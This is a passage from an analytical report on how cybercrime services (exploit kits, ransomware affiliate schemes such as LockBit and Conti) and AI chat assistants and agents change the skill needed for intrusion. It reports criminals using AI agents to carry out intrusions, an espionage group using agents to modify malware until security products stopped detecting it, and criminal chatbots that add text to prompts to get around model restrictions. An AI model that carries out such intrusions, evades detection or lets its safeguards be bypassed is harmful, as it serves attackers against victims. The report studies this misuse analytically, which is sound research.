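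The comparison suggests that unskilled people use a service when it leaves them almost nothing to do and the attack itself is what they want. Someone who rents Blackhole still has to make money from the infected computers by stealing from them, sending spam through them or selling access to them. Unskilled intruders are therefore more likely to be found among users of cheap tools for spying on individuals than among exploit kit customers, although the evidence for this is one police operation that the researchers mention in passing.

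### The decline of the kits

Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* (2016) describes the rise and fall of the exploit kit trade. The security company counted 28 active kits in 2013, 10 in 2015 and seven in the first half of 2016. The number of new kits began falling earlier, from 20 in 2012 to two in 2015.

Changes to browsers removed many of the weaknesses that kits depended on. Kits often attacked plug-ins, add-on programs such as Java and Flash that ran inside the browser. In 2013 Java's makers tightened its default security settings, and major browsers began to block plug-ins. Allodi found that the number of new Java exploits on the Russian-language forum fell sharply after that year. Police arrested the prominent member in 2013 too, so it is hard to separate the effect of policing from that of better software.

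Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (2013) reports that Blackhole's author had profited from renting out the kit and was buying custom exploits for a more expensive product, offered to far fewer people. That product appeared to be behind a wave of online extortion. By 2016, kits were delivering several families of ransomware.

Researchers know much less about where the customers went. They tracked kits through web addresses and advertisements, so they lost sight of the customers when a kit shut down. Some customers may have moved to ransomware or infected email attachments, and others may have given up. The difference matters because the kits' decline was a natural experiment. If people with little skill had no other way to break into computers, many of them should have stopped attacking when the kits disappeared. Without a record of individual customers, nobody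 can check whether they did.

### Did kits lower the barrier?

Van Wegberg and colleagues describe the usual theory as one in which "knowing what to buy" replaces technical knowledge. The theory is largely right about infecting poorly updated home computers through their browsers. Before exploit kits, this required someone who could write or adapt attack code. With a rented kit, a person who could do neither had a real chance of success, provided that they could configure their malware and find or buy visitors.

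Exploit kits did less to lower the skill needed to break into a chosen target. A kit infects whoever visits its web page with outdated software. It cannot be pointed at a particular company, and if an employee's laptop is infected, the kit doesn't help the attacker move through the company's network. Someone who could rent the Blackhole kit was still far from able to carry out the kind of ransomware attack that shuts down a hospital.

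It is much less certain whether the attacker population changed, because the market studies counted web addresses, downloads, listings and sellers, but not buyers. Infections could have multiplied without any new attackers, since established operations such as Rustock used pay-per-install heavily.

The analysis of Zeus configuration files identified 2,131 separate botnets, or networks of infected computers, between January 2009 and March 2013. This is the closest thing to a count of customers. The number is large for a product that once cost thousands of euros, which suggests that use spread well beyond a small circle of experts. But one person could run several botnets, and a group could share one. The figure also does not show how skilled the users were or what they had done before.

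Court cases provide a count of people, but many of those people never touched the malware. By 2012 American courts had sentenced at least 24 defendants in Zeus cases, including foreign students the gangs had recruited to open bank accounts under false identities. These students were new to cybercrime, and most probably needed no computer skills. Zeus's growth created work for them because the gangs needed accounts to receive the stolen money, not because hacking had become easier.

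The evidence best supports the claims that exploit kits made browser attacks available to people who could not have written them, and that some beginners tried to use the kits. It is weak on whether beginners became a larger share of successful intruders. To settle that, researchers would need a kit's customer list and a record of what each customer had been doing before first paying for the kit.

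## Ransomware affiliates: who joined and who made money

In February 2024, police took over the systems of LockBit, a ransomware group that worked through affiliates, and obtained something close to a customer list. Two leaks, from the Conti group in 2022 and from LockBit in 2025, added chat logs, payrolls and payment records. Researchers can therefore follow some affiliates from when they joined until they were paid, which they could not do for people who rented exploit kits. They still know very little about what skills the affiliates had before joining.

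### What the group supplies and what the affiliate does

The people who run an affiliate scheme are called its operators. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian National with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware*, Dmitry Khoroshev, LockBit's alleged developer, arranged the ransomware's design and recruited affiliates. He also allegedly ran the affiliates' online control panel and the website that published data stolen from victims who refused to pay.

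*Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) lists the affiliate's jobs as getting into the victim's network, deploying the ransomware, negotiating, and receiving and sharing the payment.

In *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, Gray, Manatova and colleagues reconstructed how LockBit affiliates worked, using a LockBit database that intruders leaked in May 2025. A new affiliate registered and used LockBit's panel to create a "build", a copy of the ransomware made for a particular type of system. The affiliate entered the victim's website and estimated revenue, then had to get the build running on the victim's machines. The ransom note directed the victim to a private chat, where the affiliate named a price. If the victim asked for proof that the files were recoverable, the affiliate passed a few to the operator, who returned them decrypted, often hours later.

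In most schemes, the victim pays the operator, who passes on the affiliate's share. LockBit instead let affiliates collect the ransom and send the operator 20 percent. The operator handed over the tool to unlock the victim's files only after receiving this commission, so an affiliate who didn't pay could not unlock them.

Other groups split the money in similar ways. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) traced payments to Conti and found that the group kept between 5 and 40 percent, most often 20. Cable and colleagues found that, across many groups, affiliates tended to keep a larger share of larger ransoms. Affiliates could also move to another group for a better commission. These terms suggest that people able to break into a wealthy company were scarcer than ransomware, although groups might have lowered their cut to compete even if capable affiliates had been plentiful,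 because copying software costs almost nothing.

Vojtáš (2025) reports in *Ransomware Inc. The Business Model Behind LockBit's Millions* that LockBit's affiliates either gained access to a network themselves or bought it from an access broker. Those who bought access skipped the first stage of the intrusion but still had to gain wider permissions and reach the important machines.

LockBit's point-and-click panel made ransomware easy to produce, but an affiliate could use that ransomware only after getting into a network. Officials have sometimes made the affiliate's job sound easier than that. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, said that the panel made deploying ransomware "accessible to those with lower degrees of technical skill".

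### From vetted recruits to anyone with $777

In January 2020 LockBit's administrator told a criminal forum that the group cared about the quality of its affiliates, not their number. Conti was more specific when it advertised for partners in late 2021, and a beginner would have met none of its requirements. It wanted penetration testers (people trained to break into networks) who could get past security products and deal with backups, people who already controlled infected company computers, and people who could write convincing emails to chosen targets.

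LockBit later made it easier to join. According to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* (May 2024), affiliates had been paying thousands to join. In December 2024, after police had damaged its reputation, LockBit began selling access to a basic panel for $777 without vetting buyers. Searchlight Cyber quotes LockBit's leader as saying that anyone could start within five minutes, and that those who proved to be experienced penetration testers would get a more advanced panel. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* describes another relaunch in September 2025, with a deposit of about $500.

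The change makes LockBit a useful test. If people had lacked only the software, removing the vetting and most of the cost should have produced many new affiliates who could carry out attacks.

### What became of 194 affiliates

The National Crime Agency identified 194 people who had used LockBit's services as affiliates up to February 2024. Of these, 148 built attacks, meaning that they used LockBit's panel to prepare ransomware, and 119 went on to negotiate with victims, which the agency took as proof that they had deployed it. Apparently 80 of those 119 received a ransom and 39 never did.

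Some of the 46 affiliates who built nothing may have been unable to get into a network, while others may have joined shortly before the takedown or lost interest. Another 29 built attacks but never negotiated. Some of them probably failed to get the ransomware running, and others may have hit victims who restored their files from backups and never opened the chat.

The 39 affiliates who negotiated without being paid had already broken in and deployed the ransomware, so they should count when judging how much skill intrusion requires. Including them, 119 affiliates, or 61 percent of the total, completed at least one intrusion. Only 41 percent of all affiliates were apparently paid.

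A success rate of 61 percent is high for a group supposedly full of beginners. People who paid thousands to join presumably had some reason to think they could use what they were buying. But the agency did not publish their backgrounds, and the rate includes anyone who succeeded at least once, however often they failed.

LockBit also caused enormous damage with few affiliates. They built more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024, and at least 2,110 victims entered some form of negotiation, about 18 for each affiliate who negotiated. LockBit claimed to have expelled one affiliate for attacking a children's hospital, but that affiliate stayed in the scheme, built 127 attacks and negotiated with 50 victims. Repeated attacks by the same affiliates mattered more to LockBit, then the world's most prolific ransomware group, than the arrival of many new people.

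After the takedown, the number of active affiliates fell to 69, and the agency judged that less sophisticated affiliates were carrying out the remaining attacks. This does not necessarily mean that beginners took the experts' place, because average skill also falls when the best affiliates leave without being replaced, as in the invented forum.

### LockBit without the vetting

The database leaked in 2025 covers the $777 panel from December 2024 to April 2025. The panel's users can be compared with the affiliates police had identified earlier.

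| Stage reached | Affiliates up to February 2024 | Affiliates from December 2024 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 194 | 75 |
| Built an attack | 148 (76%) | 54 (72%) |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 (61%) | 35 (47%) |
| Apparently received a ransom | 80 (41%) | 10 (13%) |

The share of affiliates who made money fell by about two-thirds between the two periods. Gray and colleagues describe a steeper fall in the success rate, from 54 percent to 11.5 percent, but they count the 148 affiliates who built attacks as 148 attacks. The 54 percent is the share of those affiliates who were paid, while the 11.5 percent is the share of attacks that led to a payment.

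Less skilled recruits are one likely reason. Gray and colleagues suggest that LockBit may have set a low fee to attract inexperienced affiliates after well-known ones had left. They also note that most users managed to create ransomware with the panel, but only 13 percent of the builds led to a compromised victim. That figure probably understates how often affiliates succeeded, because they often made several builds for the same victim.

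The recruits also had less time to collect a ransom. The database covers little more than four months, so some may have received their first payment after that period. Victims had new reasons not to pay, because police had revealed that LockBit kept stolen data it had promised to delete and that its decryption tools sometimes failed. Among affiliates who reached a negotiation, the share who were paid fell from 67 percent in the earlier period to 29 percent in the later one. Distrust of LockBit could explain much of that drop even if the newcomers were just as good at breaking in.

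Success was also very uneven. The researchers confirmed 18 ransom payments totaling about $2.5 million, of which a single payment accounted for about $2.1 million. The other 17 averaged roughly $20,000 each before LockBit took its share.

Few people registered for the open panel either. LockBit's system created an invitation record whenever someone followed a registration link, and only 72 of the 3,693 records in the database led to a completed registration. Some of the other clicks may have come from researchers or police, and one person could have clicked several times, but most visitors evidently needed more than curiosity and $777 to become affiliates.

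Some of the people who registered for the version of LockBit that anyone could join already had experience with ransomware. The database lists 43 registrations as paid in Bitcoin, but Gray and colleagues found matching payments for only ten. Vojtáš suggests that affiliates who had not paid the fee may have belonged to LockBit before the panel existed. In April 2025, some affiliates also moved ransom money that they had collected before the panel opened.

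### Conti's office workers

The ransomware group Conti needed many people who never broke into computers. In February 2022, a Ukrainian security researcher leaked about 168,000 of the group's internal messages. Gray and colleagues analysed them and found programmers, system administrators, negotiators and recruiters working under managers who approved salaries and expenses. One manager listed teams totalling 81 people, including one who had not started yet, with a monthly wage bill of $146,294, or about $1,800 each.

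Conti found some of these workers on ordinary Russian job sites. Its advertisements asked for web developers, data analysts, designers and others, and often hid what the work was for. In the chats, employees wondered why their wages came in cryptocurrency and why nobody would name the company.

A programmer who answered one of Conti's job advertisements could be new to crime but very good at the work, so a lack of criminal experience doesn't imply a lack of skill. Conti brought such people into the ransomware business without making intrusion any easier for a novice. Many of them shouldn't be counted as attackers at all, because they wrote software for intruders rather than attempting intrusions themselves.

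The group did try to teach people to attack. In August 2021 an angry affiliate leaked the group's training materials, which included a playbook for breaking into company networks. A manual like this can explain techniques, but it helps less with troubleshooting, where some Zeus buyers had got stuck a decade earlier.

Conti could afford its staff. Gray and colleagues traced $77.9 million in ransom payments to the group, including the affiliates' shares, and $31.2 million in expenses. The income figure is probably far too low, since Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company, estimated that Conti took in $180 million in 2021 alone.

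### Why affiliate schemes earned more

Before affiliate schemes took over, most ransomware was commodity ransomware, in which one person or a small team wrote a program, spread it as widely as possible and demanded the same modest sum from every victim. Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis (2022), in *A Tale of Two Markets*, compared the income from the two models using 13,497 payments worth about $101 million. The 71 commodity operations in their data earned $5.5 million in total, while the 16 affiliate schemes earned $95.7 million.

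The average income was about $77,000 for a commodity operation and $6 million for an affiliate scheme. The gap between individuals must have been smaller, because many affiliates could share a scheme's income. The data came partly from volunteers' reports, and the researchers warn that their records were unusually complete for some groups, such as NetWalker, the highest earner.

Oosthoek and colleagues describe commodity operators as technically adept and affiliates as less skilled, and say that affiliate schemes lowered the barrier to entry. They cite Conti's playbook as an example of how novices could now break into company networks. This describes how the schemes work, since the payment data don't measure anyone's ability.

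The affiliate model surely lowered the programming skill needed, because affiliates no longer had to write ransomware. But it also increased the rewards for knowing how to find an organisation's important systems and reach them. Commodity ransomware usually locked a single device, so someone could write it and earn money from it without learning to do this. The larger ransoms came from attacks on whole organisations, which required that skill.

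LockBit's operator, Khoroshev, profited from it more than anyone else, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Prosecutors allege that victims paid at least $500 million in ransoms and that he received at least $100 million of it. He took a fifth of every ransom that affiliates collected, while affiliates with no successful attacks earned nothing.

### More attacks, more groups, less money

Ransomware payments have not grown as fast as attacks. Chainalysis estimates that victims paid about $820 million in 2025, 8 percent less than the year before (The Defiant, *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*). Cable and colleagues cite the company's yearly estimates up to 2023, and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports Chainalysis's estimates of how many victims paid.

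| Year | Estimated ransom payments | Estimated share of victims who paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $220 million | – |
| 2020 | $905 million | – |
| 2021 | $983 million | – |
| 2022 | $567 million | 79% |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | 72% |
| 2024 | about $890 million, calculated from the 8 percent fall | 64% |
| 2025 | about $820 million | 29% |

The estimates change as investigators identify more payments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* notes that the 2025 total may reach or pass $900 million. The payment rates are also much higher than the rate in LockBit's leaked records, where 18 of 118 confirmed victims paid, so the trend in these rates is more informative than their exact level.

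Ransomware groups claimed about 50 percent more attacks in 2025 than in 2024, while the share of victims who paid fell by more than half. If that payment rate applies to the claimed attacks, about a third fewer victims paid. Total income held up because the median payment rose from about $12,700 to nearly $60,000. Attackers were doing more work for fewer, larger payments, which should have favoured those able to break into big organisations.

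The number of claimed attacks kept rising in 2026. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the research company Comparitech counted 2,627 between July and September, more than in any earlier quarter. *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) reports almost 3,000 for the same months. Such counts depend heavily on what the groups themselves announce. After its takedown, LockBit filled its new website with old victims and took credit for attacks that used other groups' ransomware.

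New groups were also appearing quickly. Gray and colleagues had counted about 80 groups that set up websites for stolen data in the first few years after the practice began in 2019. By July 2026, more than one new ransomware group was emerging every week, or more than 50 a year, according to the security company Black Kite (Palmer, 2026, *A New Ransomware Threat Actor Emerges Every Week, Warns Report*). But criminals often restart under a new name, as the people behind an earlier group called Ryuk apparently did with Conti, so a new group may consist entirely of people from an older one.

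The market also became less concentrated. Davison (2026), in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*, reports Check Point's finding that the ten largest groups accounted for less than half of observed activity in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest concentration it had recorded. Palmer reports that two groups, Qilin and The Gentlemen, still dominated the quarter's attacks. Apparently, a few groups had grown large while the rest of the market split into smaller ones.

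Chainalysis attributes the scattering to police action against several major gangs, The Record reports. The company says this left many smaller, independent operations, often with ransomware so badly made that victims could recover their files with decryption tools. The people who made it may have been skilled intruders rather than beginners, since an affiliate who had spent years breaking into companies with LockBit's software might never have written any ransomware.

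People could also work alone without writing their own ransomware. In September 2022 someone leaked the software used to build LockBit's ransomware, and outsiders began using it without paying commission. They did not get the operator's other services, such as its negotiation and data-leak sites.

Another reason some of the latest attacks need little technical skill is that they rely on deceiving people. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes several groups that target senior partners at law firms by email and telephone. The caller tricks the partner into handing over data from a laptop and goes no further into the firm's network. A persuasive caller could do this without knowing how to run a conventional ransomware attack. Some attackers were also using AI agents by 2026, so that year's totals don't isolate the effect of affiliate schemes.

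### New people, or a better way to organise the old ones?

The best-documented cases involve experienced criminals who did not need LockBit to teach them computer crime. Computer Weekly's *Unmasked* reports that the National Crime Agency identified Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, right-hand man to the leader of the established cybercrime group Evil Corp, as a LockBit affiliate. Searchlight Cyber adds that several other Evil Corp members had worked with LockBit too. American prosecutors have charged Mikhail Matveev with using several kinds of ransomware, including LockBit.

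But police concentrate on prominent criminals, so such cases reveal little about the typical affiliate. The LockBit figures cover more people and are consistent with many of them having joined with modest skills. They also show that a large share of affiliates never completed an intrusion or never made money from one, especially after LockBit stopped vetting recruits.

The people most likely to have gained from affiliate schemes were those with intermediate skills, who could break into a company but could not write reliable ransomware, host a leak site or set up a payment system. The schemes lowered the skill they needed, giving them a much better chance of running an attack. Novices gained far less, even if they could afford to buy access from a broker, because neither the operator nor the broker did the work between entering the network and launching the ransomware.

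## What an agent replaces, compared with a bought service

An agent can attempt the work inside a victim's network that ransomware services left to their customers. But beginners already had scripts and rented services, and since late 2022 they have also had chat assistants. The skill an agent adds is therefore what it supplies beyond these older kinds of help.

### One failed step, four kinds of help

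Suppose a beginner has a working password for a small company's network and tries to reach the server that stores its customer records. The attempt fails because the server runs a newer version of its software than the beginner expected.

A ready-made script for the older version just stops. The beginner has to work out why, and then change the script or find another.

A rented service helps only with problems in the part that the provider runs. Someone who sells a ransomware kit promises working ransomware, but the help desk has no obligation to find the customer a route to the right server.

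A chat assistant can explain the error and suggest a correction, which the beginner carries out by hand. An agent receives the error message directly, can check which version the server runs, and tries something else.

| | Ready-made script | Rented service with a help desk | Chat assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user must still know | Which script suits the target and how to run it | What to buy, and how to do whatever the service leaves out | What to ask and how to carry out each step | How to set the agent up, choose a target and judge the result |
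| What happens when a step fails | The script stops | Staff repair the provider's side, and the customer handles the rest | The user reports the error and tries the suggested fix | The agent reads the error and tries again |
| What it costs | Often nothing | A fee or a share of the proceeds | A subscription, or nothing | Payment for the model's work, even if the attack fails |
| Whom the user must trust | The author, who may have hidden a back door | The provider, who may cheat customers or lose their records to the police | The model, and the company that runs it | The same, plus whoever wrote the agent's software |
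| What the user learns | Something, if the script needs repair | Mostly how to be a customer | Something, if the user studies the answers | Possibly nothing |

### Why troubleshooting matters most

Collier, Clayton and colleagues write in *Cybercrime is (often) boring* that the buyer of an exploit kit once had to find an honest seller in communities full of fraud, pay an often high price, make the kit work, and turn the results into money. They argue that cybercrime generally reached a large scale only when someone ran the equipment and rented out its use to customers, who then needed "no technical skill whatsoever".

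Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a summary of the same research, says services let the skill barrier fall "to near zero". That is accurate for the booters the researchers studied, where the customer only names a target, but not for ransomware, since about two in five LockBit affiliates never got as far as negotiating with a victim.

The difference comes from where failures occur. A provider can prevent many of them by running identical software on its own servers, and can answer questions about the rest. Zeus subscriptions worked this way and, as Hutchings and Clayton note, reduced the buyer's risk of getting no results. But a provider cannot standardise the victims' networks, so it cannot prevent failures there in the same way.

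Exploit kits avoided this problem by trying the next visitor when no attack worked on one. They were still worth renting because visitors cost little to attract.

An intruder inside a chosen company has one victim and needs a series of steps to work. Suppose there are ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of working the first time. Someone who gives up at the first failure will finish about 11 percent of the time. If troubleshooting fixes half of the failed steps, each step works 90 percent of the time, and the chance of finishing rises to 35 percent. If it fixes nine in ten failed steps, the chance of finishing is 82 percent.

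These figures are invented and ignore the risk that repeated attempts will alert a defender. But the intruder's technique is the same in all three cases, and only the ability to recover from failure changes. Scripts lack that ability, and services could supply it only for their own part of the crime.

An agent can also be faster. Zeus buyers who asked a forum for help might wait a day or get no answer, while the agent in the Sysdig case needed about half a minute.

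Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who delegated troubleshooting in this way. Suspected affiliates of an extortion group gave the model a general goal, such as using a stolen password. The model examined the victim's systems, wrote and ran scripts, and kept working until it finished. The company says that very often the person in charge may not have understood the system under attack.

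However, these people already had a supply of stolen passwords and a way to extort victims. Their cases show that an intruder can hand troubleshooting to an agent, but not that a novice could have run the same operation.

### What a specialist provides that an agent does not

A service provider loses money when the product stops working. Collier and colleagues interviewed people who ran booters and found that stability and reliability were the key to success. The largest booters ran dozens of servers, which few competent people were willing to manage. When one of those people left, a booter could quickly lose its reputation and customers. Providers also ran ticket systems or live chats for customers who had trouble paying or could not understand the service.

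One advantage of a bought service is that when one customer reports a fault, the provider can fix it for all of them. An agent fixes the fault for one user, and the next user's agent may have to solve the same problem again.

AI companies have the opposite incentive, because they want to keep criminals from using their models and ban those they catch. The makers of free agent frameworks have no duty to criminal users either. In November 2026 the security company ThreatBook discontinued the open-source version of its AI tool for testing defenses after attackers abused it, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). A beginner could still get the software from independent copies, but without support from the company that had maintained it.

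Agents can do some malware maintenance themselves. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then modified and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Clients of pay-per-install services once had to do this work themselves. But skilled operators had designed the group's system and stepped in when it needed refining.

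Judging the result is also harder with an agent. A booter customer can see that a website has gone offline, but an agent's user may have only the agent's report that it copied the right files or encrypted them in a way that allows recovery. In the Sysdig case, a novice might have discovered the apparently faulty encryption only after a victim had paid and complained.

Forum members in the study by Hughes and colleagues had much the same trouble checking AI-written code. Automatic retries help when a failure produces an error message, but if an attack runs smoothly and does the wrong thing, the agent has no sign that anything needs correcting.

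### Paying for the model and trusting the seller

A LockBit affiliate owed no commission if an attack failed, but an agent's user pays for the model's work whether or not the attack succeeds. The costs of RAND's test runs suggest that the amounts can be small. Forum members in Hughes and colleagues' study often reached the usage limits on their AI accounts quickly and looked for cheap premium accounts.

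Some intruders avoid paying for AI by stealing an API key, a code that lets software use a customer's paid AI account. The activity then appears to come from the key's rightful owner. Anthropic reports that one political activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Brokers buy stolen keys and pass them to resellers, who use each one until it runs out. A beginner who cannot steal a key can therefore buy one, but is then relying on the market for services again.

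Buyers of cheap AI access face the same sort of fraud that Zeus buyers did. One group in Anthropic's report sold discounted access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic login details, and the group sold these to other resellers.

A skilled user might notice that the answers had become worse or that the software was behaving strangely, but an unskilled user would probably blame the model or the target.

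### Borrowed skill

Repairing scripts can make people better programmers. Customers of a service have less chance to learn, and Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge researchers, reported that even the administrators and support staff of such services picked up little advanced skill.

A chat assistant can teach a skill, but it can also let people do the work without learning how. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Korean workers who used false identities to get programming jobs at foreign companies. They appeared unable to write basic code or solve routine problems without Claude, even though they used it for work every day. Hughes and colleagues quote a forum member who warned that using AI for code also weakens skills a person already has.

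An agent's user doesn't get even the little practice that comes from copying commands and reading errors. They can become capable of an intrusion in an afternoon and lose that ability just as quickly when the company closes their account. Customers of a rented service also lose it when police shut the service down. In both cases, an intrusion takes little skill only while the help is available, whereas someone who has learned the technique keeps it.

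### The criminal chatbots of 2023

Sellers began offering AI services to criminals within months of ChatGPT's release. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums and found 14 such services. The first appeared in April 2023. Most wrote malicious code on request, and many also wrote phishing emails.

Most of the services the researchers could examine were ordinary models under other names. Some sent requests to OpenAI's models with added text meant to get around the restrictions, and others used freely available models that had no restrictions. A seller therefore needed little more than an account and a website.

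Most of the chatbot services cost between $10 and $199, usually per month. Lin and colleagues compare this with a ready-made computer worm, a program that spreads by itself, on sale for $399. But a chatbot's customer still had to describe the program, assemble it and get it running, and two months at $199 cost about as much as the worm.

To test quality, the researchers sent each service 31 malicious requests, three times each. Some services produced runnable code that antivirus software did not detect. The researchers concluded that people with limited technical skills could now produce complicated attacks. However, they tested only the code, so the study does not show that a beginner could have used it in an intrusion.

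Many customers may have received nothing they could use. Three of the services took the researchers' money and never gave them access. One of them collected $28,325 in 84 payments in less than two months, so its income is evidence of demand but not of satisfied users.

By March 2024 only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained still worked. Three had failed because OpenAI retired the models behind them, and two because their websites had closed. These sellers could not maintain their products as a booter's staff could, because the most important part, the model, belonged to someone else.

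The models and the market have changed a great deal since then. The services in the study were chat assistants, not agents. Hughes and colleagues found that discussion of chatbots made for crime declined from early 2024, as forum members turned to bypassing the restrictions on mainstream models.

### Ransomware from a seller who could not write it

Sellers can also use AI to make ordinary criminal products without buyers knowing. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a seller in Britain who had advertised ransomware since at least January of that year. The basic program cost $400, a kit with a control panel cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from security software cost $1,200. The seller had built all of these with Claude and apparently could not write or fix the difficult parts without it. Anthropic concluded that technical competence was being "outsourced rather than acquired".

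The case is good evidence that AI lowered the skill needed to become a supplier. It is much weaker evidence about customers, because Anthropic gives no figures for sales or victims. A buyer received conventional ransomware at about the price of LockBit's $777 panel and still had to break into a network to use it.

The buyer also got weaker support than a specialist would offer. The seller was not an expert, so if the program failed, the seller could only take the problem back to the model, and Anthropic had banned the account.

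### AI services on sale in 2026

By mid-2026, underground markets offered a wider range of products. Meredith Burkart of the security company Halcyon told Axios in July that they were selling mainstream models with their restrictions removed, models that criminals had developed themselves, and tools that made sophisticated attacks easier to launch. Her colleague Cynthia Kaiser had described this market's growth a month earlier (Muncaster, 2026, *Infosecurity Europe*).

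Some of the products closely resembled those of 2023. In September, the security company Sophos found an unrestricted AI service sold by subscription that could generate malware (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*). In December, the Russian news outlet CNews reported that sellers were passing off ordinary AI models to beginners as hacking software, with ordinary subscriptions costing $20 to $50 (*Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО*, 2026).

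A newer kind of product combines an agent with a service. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found criminal forums selling an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen API keys. A package like this could spare a beginner from setting up an agent and paying for a model. The buyer would depend on the agent to troubleshoot and on the seller to supply keys.

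Most of these reports come from companies that sell protection against such attacks. They describe what was for sale, but not how many people bought it or whether beginners succeeded with it.

### A replacement or one more product?

Agents compete most directly with people who sell coding and configuration. Hughes and colleagues saw forum members ask for bots that could navigate online marketplaces while appearing human. Others generally told them to use the AI companies' own agents, and no market for such bots developed. In 2026, members also complained that prices for software services were dropping and freelance work was becoming scarce. This may have been because customers were doing the work themselves with AI, or because more sellers were using AI to compete for it.

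Agents are a poor substitute for services that sell something other than know-how. A beginner may still need a stolen password, a server whose owner ignores complaints, or someone to launder the ransom. Agents could even increase demand for stolen passwords by helping each buyer use more of them.

The trade in agents themselves was slow to appear. On the forums they studied, Hughes and colleagues found no market up to December 2025 for AI services that would set up servers, run botnets or turn stolen goods into cash. In the first half of 2026, they saw members requesting and advertising AI "skills", apparently packaged instructions for agents, and many fake offers to resell Claude access. The forum data end in July, before the products that Sophos and Bitsight described came to light.

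The size of this trade will depend partly on how hard it is to get a capable model without paying a criminal. Sabin's free frameworks already supply the software around the model, so if anyone could also run a strong open-weight model cheaply, sellers would have little to offer except convenience. Working access should stay valuable if AI companies' restrictions hold.

Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the price of illicit AI image services as a measure of how well safeguards work. Prices for hacking services could be tracked the same way, but they would need careful interpretation. *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия* (Antipov, 2026) gives the price of a subscription in August as $8. That could mean that capable models had become easy to get, that the seller was using stolen keys, or that the product was hardly worth having.

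## Experiments with beginners: AI as adviser and AI as operator

Experiments are better evidence of whether AI helps beginners break into computers than advertisements for hacking tools, which don't show whether any beginner who bought the tool succeeded. In an experiment, researchers see who fails as well as who succeeds. The most direct evidence comes from RAND's trial of chat assistants and its retest of the same challenges with an agent.

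### Chat assistants in the 2025 trial

AISI commissioned the trial, which ended in January 2026, to learn how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. Aguirre and colleagues gave the 157 participants eight hours to work on three attack chains, each a series of linked tasks that made up a complete attack. The tasks involved working with networks, attacking operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Besides GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the half with access to AI could consult OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only as chat assistants.

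The researchers compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in security.

| Effect of access to AI | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who finished the easiest chain | Up 18 percentage points | Up 5 percentage points |
| Speed of those who finished a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |
| Success on the harder chains | Nearly everyone failed, with or without AI | Nearly everyone failed, with or without AI |

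AI helped novices most on the first questions in each chain, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. It gave beginners some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. This help lowers the skill needed for intrusion only if it enables some people to reach the end. It may also keep beginners trying when they would otherwise have given up, and the researchers advised companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

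The models refused at least one request from half of the roughly 78 participants who had AI access. Of those participants, 40 percent, or about 16 people, had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured the help available from models with working safeguards. An equally capable model without them might have helped more.

### What "statistically insignificant" means here

Most of the uplift estimates were statistically insignificant. Even if AI made no difference, chance could fairly easily have produced gaps as large as those the researchers saw, because slightly more skilled participants happened to land in one group. AI may still have had an effect.

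An invented example shows how little a trial of this size can settle. Suppose 78 of the participants were novices, and 15 of the 39 with AI finished the easiest chain, compared with 8 of the 39 without it. The difference is 18 percentage points, the same as RAND's result, but that is only seven more people. The usual 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, would run from about minus 2 points to plus 38. The result would therefore be consistent with AI slightly hindering novices or nearly tripling their chance of finishing.

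A larger trial could narrow that range. Researchers would need nearly 100 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 18 points. Walsh (2024) argued that the differences observed in earlier experiments with chatbots and biology could likewise have been statistically significant with many more participants.

The suggestion that AI helps novices more than technical people is even less certain. It depends on the difference between two uncertain estimates, 18 points for novices and 5 for technical people. In the invented example, the margin of error on that difference would be roughly 30 points either way.

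The speed figures cover only people who finished. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, it added slow finishers to the AI group, and the true gain in speed could be larger than 2.2 times. But there were probably few finishers to compare, and the differences in speed were not statistically significant either.

RAND's trial provides fairly good evidence that the chat assistants of 2025 could not get people of this skill through the harder chains in eight hours, since nearly everyone in the trial failed them. If none of 78 people with AI had finished one, the true success rate for such people would be unlikely to exceed about 4 percent. The result for the easiest chain leaves open whether AI helped a great deal or not at all.

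Counting steps instead of complete successes can reveal smaller effects. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a study for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Che, Poveda and colleagues gave 38 novices eight simple attack tasks and recorded 101 attempts. Those who received code from mid-2025 models got an average of 0.88 steps further than those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). Weaker performers gained the most. However, a second analysis comparing results task by task found no significant effect.

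### The same challenges with an agent

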